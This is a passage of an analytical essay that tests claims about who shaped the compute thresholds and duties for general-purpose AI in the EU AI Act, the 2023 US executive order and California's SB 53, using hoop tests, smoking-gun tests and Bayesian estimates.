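*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces the rules on general-purpose AI from the first proposal to the deal of December 2023. Two presidency notes, both titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), cover the last weeks in more detail. The first is dated 17 October, and the second was circulated on 28 November. The last version in the table is the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general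 purpose AI systems* (2023), from the day the final trilogue began.

| Date | Version | General-purpose AI | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with the companies that use them | None |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency | A separate article, which excludes it | None |
| June 2022 | French presidency | Some of the duties for high-risk AI, if the system may serve high-risk uses | None |
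| December 2022 | Council position | Similar, with the details left to a later act | None |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Direct duties for developers of "foundation models" | Guidelines on what counts as a "large training run" |
| 17 October 2023 | Presidency note | Extra duties for "very capable" models | Yes, but no figure |
| 28 November 2023 | Presidency compromise | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | 10^26 |
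| 6 December 2023 | Compromise text | The same class, with stricter duties | 10^25 |

### Who brought in general-purpose AI

The strongest version of the first claim, that the Future of Life Institute put general-purpose AI into the text of the Act, nearly fails on the institute's own evidence. In May 2022 the institute published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which made detailed proposals for how the Act should treat these systems. The paper notes that the Slovenian presidency had already introduced an article on them, so the paper came too late to have raised the subject.

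The Future of Life Institute may have made an earlier request. Its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, lists a position paper from August 2021, three months before the Slovenian text. But the Slovenian article excluded general-purpose AI. If the institute did persuade the presidency to take up the subject, the presidency then did the opposite of what, by the following spring, the institute was requesting.

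The institute more plausibly helped to turn the exclusion into a set of duties. The draft articles in its May 2022 paper would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse, check regularly for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. An outside body would have assessed each system before it went on the market. The original developer would normally have been responsible, even when other companies built products on its system. About a month later, on 15 June 2022, the French presidency produced a text that extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The claim passes the first hoop, and it passes the fourth because the text had moved from exclusion to duties. It passes the third more loosely, because the French text shared the general aim of the institute's draft but not all of its contents.

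Passing this test is only weak evidence of the institute's influence, because the change was already under way. According to the institute's paper, French officials were reviewing comments from many member states, and several parliamentary committees had suggested amendments. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had proposed a version of the institute's definition in a draft opinion. One of the paper's main arguments also came from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that if the Act left out general-purpose systems, the small companies using those systems would have to make them comply with the law, which might be impossible.

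Other groups made the same request later. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* announced a brief by researchers from several organisations, with more than 50 further signatories. Because so many people made the same request, a claim that any one of them made the difference would probably pass these hoop tests even if it were false. If a true claim has a 95% chance of passing and a false one has an 80% chance, a pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 30% to only 34%.

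The second hoop is harder to check for the French text than for later ones. Senior Commission officials and many members of the Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* used such records to count 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. But national officials wrote the 2022 draft, and these records do not cover an email to a civil servant in Paris.

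The final law kept the general idea of duties for developers, so the broad claim passes the fifth hoop. It did not keep the outside assessment, which the institute was still requesting in July 2023, when recommendations to the trilogue negotiators by the Future of Life Institute (2023) included a section on third-party conformity assessments. The October presidency note partly matched this request, with vetted external testers and independent auditors for very capable models, but neither remained by 28 November. The text of 6 December requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and test them against simulated attacks, but does not require them to bring in outsiders. A claim that the institute won mandatory outside assessment would therefore be false, regardless of its contacts in Brussels.

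Rival explanations must pass the same hoop tests. Many accounts of the Act give ChatGPT a large role. That explanation fits Parliament's June 2023 position well, but it fails for the Council's first duties because of their timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, more than five months after the French text. The Council adopted its common position a few days after the release, too soon for ChatGPT to have had much effect on the contents.

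A third possible claim is that safety groups saved the rules for these models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected comprehensive rules and wanted companies to regulate themselves through a code of conduct, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The note attributes this to pressure from AI companies in those countries. Safety groups campaigned against the change, and it largely failed. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the codes would now supplement the law and help developers comply with it. The claim passes the adjusted hoops because the threat was real and the rules survived it. But Parliament had voted for stronger rules five months earlier and had its own reasons to defend them. To show an effect, the groups would need evidence that Parliament's negotiators had been ready to give way.

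### Who proposed 10^25

Kutterer comes closest to naming a source for the threshold, writing that the "Center for AI Governance" introduced the suggestion to regulate capable models by compute. This is presumably the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. But the footnote cites a paper on trends in the compute used for machine learning, which does not show that anyone put a proposal to European lawmakers. Kutterer also cites a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, which gave 10^26 as an example of a simple threshold. The draft of 28 November used the same figure, as did the US executive order issued four weeks before the draft. Within the following week, the EU figure no longer matched either one.

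The claim has two parts, the use of compute and the choice of threshold. Compute already had a place in Parliament's June 2023 text, which required a future AI Office to issue guidelines on the thresholds that make a training run "large", but no duties depended on those thresholds. A group that first acted that autumn can therefore claim at most to have connected compute to duties.

The timing reasonably fits that claim for The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on 27 September 2023, set out a tiered system for general-purpose AI. The presidency consulted governments on its compromise proposals from 4 to 12 October, and in a note of 17 October it proposed extra duties for models above a compute threshold. In the note, the presidency credited only "researchers" with the idea of using compute, and described the intended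 threshold as the compute that officials expected the best models of 2024 and 2025 to need.

The record counts against any claim that safety groups chose the 10^25 threshold, because those that named a figure asked for a lower one. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), written for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, proposed a threshold of 10^24, which would have covered seven existing models. In early December, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) also recommended binding requirements from 10^24. It estimated that complying with Parliament's rules would cost 1.34% of the total investment in a model of that size, and 0.07% at 10^26. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called 10^25 "too high" and praised The Future Society's study.

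The claim that these groups supplied the number fails the third hoop test, but the claim that they lowered it passes. The draft went from 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days, which moved it closer to their figure of 10^24. According to The Future Society, negotiators were still considering figures anywhere from 10^21 to 10^26. If pressure for a lower number had some effect, we would expect a result between the two bargaining positions. The groups would then have influenced the number even though their own figure never entered the text.

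The number of models above each threshold gives a simpler explanation. By The Future Society's estimate, two existing models were above 10^25 and none was above 10^26, so the class created by the November draft would have been empty. Days after the deal, TechCrunch reported in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* that the Commission suggested it had picked 10^25 to capture the current generation of frontier models. Officials could have reached that conclusion on their own or by using The Future Society's count. Finding the count in a Commission file from before 6 December would be useful evidence of influence.

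The Commission's files are the right place to look. According to a line at the top of the 6 December text, bold type marks changes from the "Commission compromise proposal v2". Agence Europe's bulletin *After more than 32 hours of discussions* also reported that the deal on foundation models would be close to the Commission's proposal. This suggests that Commission staff were drafting the text when the number changed. No public document identifies who asked them to change it.

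### The companies' side of the record

Companies also wanted changes to these rules, and journalists and campaigners have documented their efforts more thoroughly than those of the safety groups. In 2023 TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that OpenAI argued just before the release of ChatGPT, as Microsoft did in March 2023, that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

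The OpenAI claim does about as well on the five hoop tests as the Future of Life Institute's. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had replaced that idea with specific duties for foundation models, and the high-risk label did not return in the final law. OpenAI had made its request beforehand, reached officials and got something close to what it wanted. But Google and Microsoft were lobbying too, and Voss had objected that the March proposal would cover many harmless activities. The evidence is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that OpenAI's paper mattered. It is also weak evidence against the safety groups' influence, since they may have helped to create the duties while OpenAI kept them lighter.

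Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) makes a stronger claim, that lobbying by two European start-ups, Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, "tipped the scales". Both had unusually good access to government. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat in August. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications but not models, a point the government took up. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, the founder of another French start-up, Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and seen an announcement based on it the next.

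This is better evidence than a list of meetings, because it includes the request, the access and the matching government position in the right order. It supports the claim that companies influenced the French and German positions. The fifth hoop test counts against the claim that they determined the Act, because Aleph Alpha wanted no regulation of models and the Act regulates them. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that negotiators removed most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed, such as fundamental rights checks, and that both companies' leaders were content with the result. This supports the narrower claim that the start-ups helped to weaken the rules.

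Even the narrower claim does not explain the last change to the threshold. A higher figure would have suited companies that wanted to stay out of the systemic-risk class, but the figure fell. In the same eight days, developers of systemic-risk models became obliged to carry out adversarial testing, while developers of smaller models no longer had to run standardised evaluations. Google had opposed the approach altogether, and its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned that the thresholds under discussion "might not be the best proxies" for risk. Companies may well have influenced the duties above and below the threshold, but the available record gives little reason to think that they chose compute as the measure or brought the figure down to 10^25.

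### When silence counts

No public record names the person or group behind the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. How much this should lower belief in a claim of influence over the threshold depends on the probability, q, that a true claim would have left a record somebody could find. If a false claim would leave no such record, a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of the claim by 1 − q. Odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% belief means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

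When q is 0.95, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.05, and a 30% belief falls to 2%. When q is 0.3, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.7, and the belief falls only to 23%. The first search is therefore a hoop test, while the second is close to a straw-in-the-wind test.

The rule is approximate because a record can exist even when the claim is false. Groups often send letters asking for something and have no effect, but the letters stay on file. If r is the chance of finding the record when the claim is false, the exact multiplier is (1 − q) ÷ (1 − r). For q of 0.95 and r of 0.5, it is 0.1 instead of 0.05. The more common such letters are, the less we learn from finding or not finding one.

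In closed negotiations, q varies greatly by type of evidence. It is high for the drafts. Both presidency notes are marked "LIMITE", which restricts their distribution, but both are now on the Council's website, and the December text leaked. Any compute threshold in the Council's 2022 position would be visible in the text, so its absence would refute an advocate's claim to have put one there.

For the reasons behind a draft, q is much lower. Somebody must have written the reason down (suppose the chance is 60%), the institution must have kept the document (90%) and released it (30%), and the investigator must have looked in the right file (80%). With those chances, q is only 0.13, and finding nothing lowers a 30% belief to about 27%. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that freedom of information requests can reach the Commission's records of meetings but not those of individual members of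 the Parliament. A phone call between an adviser and a parliamentary negotiator in the first week of December 2023 would probably leave no record that an outsider could find.

Sometimes an investigator can estimate q from the record. The Future of Life Institute's project page lists its August 2021 position paper and an October 2022 joint letter among its key documents on the Act, but omits the May 2022 paper on general-purpose AI and the July 2023 recommendations to the negotiators. If the list includes only about half of the institute's submissions, the absence from it of a paper asking for a 10^25 threshold should roughly halve the odds that the institute published one, lowering a 30% belief to 18%. Four documents are a small sample, but they are enough to show that the list cannot support a q of 0.95. The July 2023 recommendations also count slightly against the claim. Their headings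 cover definitions, the supply chain, outside assessment, loopholes and the AI Office, but not compute, which would probably have had a heading if the institute had made it a priority.

Several empty searches are much stronger evidence than one only if they could have failed for different reasons. Three independent searches with q of 0.3 would multiply the odds by 0.34 and lower a 30% belief to 13%. But if all three found nothing because the decisive conversation was never written down, they provide little more evidence than one. An empty search is also weaker evidence if the searcher was looking for something else. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers from Google and Microsoft through requests to the Swedish government, and published a 134-page table of changes suggested by Meta. Its aim was to expose corporate lobbying, so a safety group's absence from its collection is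 weak evidence that the group sent nothing.

A targeted request could make a lack of evidence more informative. An investigator could ask the Commission for every version of its compromise proposal between 28 November and 6 December 2023, with the emails and outside papers that staff attached to them. If the Commission released a file that appeared complete, q might rise to 0.8. An investigator who had put the chance that safety groups influenced the figure at 30% would then lower it to 8% if the file contained none of their work.

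### The attempt to update the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act itself. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief governments that September. In April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

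If safety advocates cannot get the figure changed in 2026, that is only weak evidence that they had no influence on it in 2023, because the two decisions had little in common. In 2023 three institutions were bargaining over an unfinished text against a deadline and had to agree on some number. In 2026 the Commission alone could leave the existing number in place by doing nothing. A group might easily succeed in the first setting and fail in the second. If the chance of failing to get an update is 80% for a group that had influence in 2023 and 90% for one that did not, the failure lowers the probability of earlier influence from 30% to 28%.

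The same argument would also wrongly imply that France and Germany had no influence. They wanted a higher threshold and had not obtained one by April 2026 either, yet their resistance in November 2023 plainly affected the negotiations. The stalled update is much better evidence of whether either the safety advocates or the two governments could get the Commission to move the threshold in 2025 or early 2026.

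## Smoking-gun tests: RAND and the 2023 US executive order

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has acknowledged helping with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The public record on the EU's threshold includes dated drafts, though it does not name whoever proposed the figure. No such series of drafts is public for the order, so hoop tests that compare one version with the next are of little use. A claim that RAND shaped the order needs evidence that would be hard to explain in any other way.

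The full claim is that RAND staff gave White House officials recommendations and draft text in 2023, that officials used them in the reporting rules in section 4.2 of the order, and that without RAND those rules would have been missing or different. The rules covered large computing clusters as well as models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Evidence that is hard to explain otherwise

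In influence cases, smoking guns usually take one of four forms. One is an admission against interest, a statement that harms the speaker's interests. The harm depends on the audience. When a nonprofit says in its annual report that it wrote a policy clause, the statement helps it raise money. Such a statement might appear in 30% of cases where the claim is true and 15% where it is false, so it would raise confidence in the claim from 30% to only 46%. If the nonprofit tells a hostile investigator that it wrote the clause, the corresponding figures might be 20% and 1%, and confidence would rise from 30% to 90%.

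A draft written by the group is better evidence if its date is reliable. The investigator needs a file from the group that predates the first government version containing the same text. Officials often send drafts out for comment, so without dates, either side could have copied from the other.

A shared error or odd phrase, such as the nonexistent section that Alder's memo and the state bill both cited, can reveal copying even when nobody kept the correspondence. The error or phrase has to be rare in everything else the drafters might have read. Even then, it proves only that the two texts are related, since both may derive from a third.

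Finally, an official may name the source. This evidence is strongest when the official says which clause came from which memo and has nothing to gain by flattering the group.

All four forms are mainly evidence of uptake. To show effect, an investigator also needs evidence of what would have happened otherwise, such as an earlier government version without the clause or an official's statement that nobody else had suggested it.

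### Senator Cruz's letter

Senator Ted Cruz set out the case against RAND in a letter to its president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz was the committee's senior Republican, and the presidential election was less than eight weeks away. He presented the order as part of a Democratic plan to censor Americans and called the government's AI safety standards "woke". He therefore had a strong motive to exaggerate RAND's role. He first asked RAND to explain that role in detail, which suggests that he did not know much about it.

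The letter offers four items of evidence, three of which come from a single Politico article of December 2023. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) and several other reports repeat that article, so together they should count as one source.

The first item is that Matheny "openly admitted" that RAND had assisted the White House in drafting the order. Cruz places the admission a few days before Biden signed. The remark is good evidence of contact, but it was hardly an admission against interest. There was no controversy yet, and the head of a research organisation benefits from saying that the White House uses its work. Helping officials is also RAND's ordinary business, since it runs four research centres for the federal government. The remark supports uptake a little, because officials who ask for help usually use some of it. It is not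 evidence of effect, because RAND could have assisted with rules that officials had already chosen.

RAND made a more telling statement a year after the letter, in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* (2025). A spokesperson said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" to inform it. RAND had good reason to deny as much as it truthfully could, because it depends on federal contracts and the article portrayed Matheny as an obstacle to President Trump, who had already revoked the order. The part it conceded is therefore close to certain. The spokesperson added that the researchers were responding to requests from policymakers. If so, officials had probably decided to act on the subject before RAND contributed, which is slight evidence against RAND having had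 an effect. But that detail suits RAND, so it deserves less weight than the concession.

Cruz's second item, taken from the Politico article, is a narrower statement by a RAND spokesperson, who he says "tried to minimize" the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. It adds little to Matheny's remark as evidence of contact. It is moderate evidence of uptake, since it ties RAND's advice to provisions that ended up in the order. It is the most useful of the four items as evidence of effect, because the first person to recommend a clause may have supplied the idea, while a drafter may only be writing down an official's decision. An AI researcher quoted by Politico drew the same distinction. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, the researcher objected that RAND had been "the initial recommender for key provisions" and had not simply helped the administration carry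 out its own priorities.

Even so, we have the wording only in Cruz's paraphrase, and it is ambiguous. "Initial" might mean that RAND was the first to propose something, or that it sent a preliminary version of its advice. "Some provisions" might refer only to the ones about synthetic DNA, not to any about compute.

The third item would be the smoking gun if anyone produced it. According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Besides the reporting rules, that section covers testing standards, foreign customers of cloud computing companies, critical infrastructure, biological weapons and AI-generated media. If RAND's draft was about biological weapons, the report would be accurate but wouldn't support any claim about compute. However, Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role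 in Biden's AI*, an automated summary of the article, specifically mentions the reporting requirements.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that Politico was right about the drafts, an 80% chance that the drafts covered the reporting rules, and a 70% chance that some of that text survived. The chance that RAND's text reached the reporting rules through the drafts is about 45%. The reported drafts are therefore strong evidence of contact and fairly good evidence of uptake, but poor evidence of effect, because nobody has said what was in the government's own text before the drafts arrived.

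### Six recommendations and the order

Cruz's remaining claim, which anyone can check, is that the order "captures all six" recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. Jeff Alstott, then a senior information scientist at RAND, presented them to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) on 19 September 2023, 41 days before the order. He had previously worked on technology at the White House. The table compares his requests with section 4 of the order, using the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023).

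| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report clusters above a different threshold; identity checks apply to foreign customers | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations should have to protect them from theft | Developers above 10^26 report what protection they have | Same number, weaker duty |
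| Independent assessors should examine these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of safety tests | Weak |
| Companies and government should have a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour; an advisory board on AI safety and security | None |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, should have to check their customers | A framework encourages suppliers to screen customers | Partial |
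| Suppliers should have to screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The framework encourages screening, and research funders are to make it a condition of grants; no length given | Partial |

The order takes up five of the six subjects but adopts none of the recommendations in full. Among the specifics, only the figure of 10^26 matches exactly. The cluster thresholds differ. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second have a combined speed of 10^19, while the order's threshold was 10^20, ten times as high. If the chips were twice as fast, the order's threshold would still be five times as high.

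Officials may have drawn on RAND's proposals even though the order imposed weaker duties. A president can only use powers that the Constitution or Congress has granted, and the reporting rules relied on the existing Defense Production Act. Government lawyers could have reduced a proposal for compulsory security to compulsory reporting. But a loose match is also easier to explain without RAND. For example, the identity checks built on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in January 2021, at the end of his first term. That order already dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies, and the 2023 order borrows its definitions.

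Alstott gave the 10^26 figure in his written statement but did not mention it when he spoke. In the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), he refers only to models "several times larger than any AI system made today". He was also addressing senators, while the White House wrote the order. The testimony is therefore better understood as a dated record of what a RAND expert wanted than as the route by which his ideas reached the order. Taken alone, the match between his figure and the order's is only modest evidence of uptake, and no evidence of contact or effect.

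### The reversal problem

Although the testimony came before the order, any influence may have run from the White House to RAND. An order of this length takes months to write, and RAND was helping with it. By 19 September the draft may already have contained a threshold of 10^26, and Alstott may have known that. Someone who has worked on a confidential draft can later recommend its contents in public, sincerely and without mentioning the draft. The testimony would then match the order, and RAND would appear to have influenced it, even if officials had chosen every provision themselves.

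Suppose an investigator roughly estimates a 30% chance that RAND supplied the provisions, a 20% chance that officials wrote them and RAND's experts knew what they contained, and a 50% chance that officials wrote them without RAND's experts knowing. A match like the one in the table might have a 70% chance of appearing in either of the first two cases and a 10% chance in the third. Finding the match then raises the probability that RAND supplied the provisions from 30% to 53%. An investigator who ignored the chance that Alstott had seen the draft, and used 10% for both cases where officials wrote the provisions, would get 75%.

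Reversal could also have begun much earlier. Alstott had served at the National Security Council and the White House science office before he joined RAND. At the hearing, another witness, Gregory Allen, said the two of them had left government "not that long ago". Some of what Alstott recommended in 2023 may have been what he and his White House colleagues already thought when he worked there, in which case RAND would have been returning the administration's own ideas to it.

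The differences between the testimony and the order count a little against reversal. Alstott asked for a safe harbour and for power to hold back unsafe models, and he described clusters by their number of chips. Someone working from the draft might have kept closer to it. But an adviser who had seen a confidential draft would have good reason not to quote it, and might also want to argue in public for more than officials had accepted.

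Dated documents could settle whether the reporting threshold came from RAND. If a RAND memo from the spring of 2023 proposed reporting above 10^26 operations, it would be hard to argue that RAND took the figure from the draft order, unless the draft was already that far along. A government draft with the same threshold from before RAND became involved would show that RAND was not the source.

### What officials believed already

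Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Biden White House and later became its special adviser on the subject, gave an account that supports one of the alternatives to RAND as the source of influence, the officials themselves. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that research on scaling laws between 2018 and 2020 had convinced him that "computing power was the fulcrum" of AI's importance for international affairs. He and a few colleagues brought that belief into the White House in 2021 and spent the next two years putting restrictions on chip exports to China in place.

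Buchanan's account of his own foresight deserves some scepticism, but evidence from the time supports it. In the summer of 2020, more than three years before the order, he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. RAND is therefore unlikely to have persuaded the White House in 2023 that compute mattered.

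Buchanan's account covers only part of the claim, because he was talking about export controls, which limit who can buy chips, and not about rules that make American developers report on their models. Someone can believe compute is important without wanting reporting rules or a threshold at 10^26. Buchanan's account still makes it more plausible that officials could have set such a threshold without help, because the export controls also depended on technical limits. He recalled that the team had to revise one of these limits in 2023, and said he would have liked another chance to get such parameters right.

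He discussed the order itself in December 2024 at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and transcribed in *International AI Policy* (2024). He said the order took much of the vision in the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper that predated ChatGPT, and made it "more concrete". He credited Alondra Nelson and the White House science office for the blueprint, but in that answer he credited no outside group for the order. If he had named RAND as the source of the reporting rules, that would have been close to a smoking gun. His silence is only weak evidence against RAND's influence, since officials seldom list their advisers when they summarise a policy in a few sentences.

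Outsiders other than RAND also had access to the administration. The deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, was in charge of developing its AI strategy. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, reports that he met three outside experts in the spring of 2023, including the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris. The profile is evidence that they had contact with Reed, but not that they influenced him.

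The officials and RAND also partly overlap as explanations. Matheny was a senior White House official until June 2022 and hired Buchanan there, according to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). If Matheny helped form the administration's views on compute while he worked for the president, that was not influence by RAND. The claim about RAND has to rest on what its staff did after joining it.

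### Where 10^26 came from

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published the figure of 10^26 operations in *Frontier AI Regulation* on 6 July 2023, 75 days before Alstott used it in his testimony and 116 days before the order. In an appendix on how a law might define frontier AI, they suggested covering any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations. A few paragraphs later they used the same figure for an exemption, so that smaller developers would know the rules did not apply to them. They said they had no "definite recommendation".

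The paper gives reasons for a compute threshold that would appeal to any regulator. Developers can work out in advance whether they will cross it, and anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. The paper estimates that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more. It also notes that a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models as algorithms improved.

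None of the paper's 24 authors listed RAND as an affiliation, and the acknowledgements name neither Alstott nor Matheny. This counts against a claim that RAND invented the figure, though RAND may still have brought it to the White House. Officials could also have read the paper themselves. It was well known among people working on the subject, and *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown's CSET, called it the main existing paper proposing frontier AI regulation.

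They could also have chosen the number without reading anything. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who wanted a round number above every existing model, but low enough to cover the next generation, would naturally have chosen 10^26, which is about five times that estimate. The next power of ten, 10^27, is about 50 times the estimate. Alstott gave much the same reason when he described 10^26 as several times larger than any previous system.

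The matching figure is therefore weak evidence of copying. If RAND supplied the number, the order would have, say, a 90% chance of containing it. But if RAND did not, officials might still have had a 50% chance of choosing it. On these assumptions, the match raises a 30% belief that RAND supplied the number to 44%. A more unusual figure, such as 4 × 10^25, would have been much stronger evidence. If officials had only a 1% chance of choosing it independently, a match would raise the same 30% belief to 97%.

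The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", its name for a powerful model with dangerous uses, is much better evidence of copying. In July, Anderljung and colleagues had listed four examples of dangerous capabilities. The last was "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order lists three, and the last is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The other two are helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks. Both have counterparts in the paper, in the same sequence. The order omits only the paper's example about disinformation.

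Many people worried in 2023 that an AI system might deceive its operators, so the shared idea proves little. The shared wording is much harder to explain as coincidence, because two writers would rarely both come up with the clumsy phrase "through means of deception", let alone both follow it with "obfuscation". With the figures used earlier for an ordinary smoking gun, the probability that the two texts are related would rise from 30% to 87%. If officials worked from this list, their omission of disinformation counts against Cruz's accusation that they were planning censorship, because disinformation was the item closest to it.

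The shared phrase does not show who passed it on. Half of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and other authors worked at Microsoft, the AI company Cohere, universities, a law firm and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Any of them, or RAND, could have passed the list to an official. Both texts might also derive from an earlier document. Alstott's written testimony does not contain the phrase, so it gives no particular support to the claim about RAND.

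The mixed authorship also makes it impossible to credit the number to AI safety groups rather than companies. A threshold that no existing model had crossed suited both, because advocates got a rule that would apply to the models that worried them most, while companies faced no immediate duty for the models they had already trained. Some of the authors may not have supported the threshold. The paper carries a notice that its authors did not all endorse every claim, and one of them, Sara Hooker, later became a critic of compute thresholds.

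### Contact, uptake and effect

RAND's own statements establish beyond reasonable doubt that it was in contact with officials about the order. They also make it likely that officials used some of its work, since its experts were advising on the order at the officials' request. It is plausible, and perhaps somewhat more likely than not, that officials used RAND's work in the reporting rules, but this depends on Politico's account of unpublished drafts. The record establishes only that RAND recommended the figure of 10^26 after others had published it.

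The evidence does not show that RAND affected any provision. Officials already thought compute was important, the number was public and easy to arrive at, and the identity checks built on an earlier order. RAND may still have been the reason the order made developers report on their models at all. The best hint of this is that the spokesperson referred to initial recommendations, but without saying which provisions RAND recommended.

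The lack of a published RAND draft hardly weakens the claim, because outsiders rarely see what advisers send to the White House. An investigator who obtained RAND's files would do better to search them for the order's more unusual details than for its 10^26 threshold. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It covered a computing cluster only if its machines were in one data centre, "transitively connected" by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and capable of 10^20 operations a second. None of these details is in Alstott's testimony. A RAND document that contained them and predated the government's first version would be a smoking gun for uptake. To show effect, the investigator would also need the officials' draft from before RAND's document arrived, or a credible account of what they had planned to write.

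## Named sponsors and borrowed definitions: California and New York

In California, legislative staff routinely record which outside groups sponsor a bill. The legislator who introduces a bill is its "author" (in the US Congress, that member is the "sponsor"). A California sponsor is usually an organisation that brought the author the idea, or developed the bill with the author, and then campaigns for it. Sponsors often supply draft wording, recruit supporters and send witnesses to hearings, but no rule sets how much of the text they must have written.

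State Senator Scott Wiener authored California's two main frontier AI bills: Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year later. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's "source": Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. It separately lists 45 other supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, several labour unions and the University of California. Two of these sponsors, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047, together with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

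A sponsor listing is stronger evidence than a letter of support, because a group can send a letter about a bill it has only just read. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a group supplied some of a bill's text. Letters might come from 95% of groups that supplied text and 60% of other interested groups, so a letter raises the probability only to 40%. Official listings might exist for 60% of groups that supplied text and 5% of the others, so a listing raises it from 30% to 84%.

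But the listing applies to the whole bill, and SB 53 changed greatly after its sponsors signed on. Staff named the same three sponsors in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*, written for an April 2025 hearing. At that point the bill contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) likewise describes the bill that Wiener introduced in February as largely a whistleblower bill. Wiener added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents in July. The listing is therefore good evidence that the sponsors were involved in SB 53, but it cannot show who wrote the July provisions.

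### What the author and sponsors say

In these records, neither Wiener nor the sponsors claim that the sponsors wrote particular clauses. Wiener told the legislature that the bill drew on recommendations from the expert working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. In a press release, Wiener's office named a second source, saying that SB 53 "codifies" safety commitments that companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. In a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener introduced Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action as sponsors and witnesses. This proves that they were in contact with him, but not that they drafted any of the bill.

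The sponsors also credited the working group. Encode AI (2025) announced that the July amendments would "codify" the group's recommendations. Secure AI Project and its allies wrote to legislators that the group's report "forms the foundation for SB 53".

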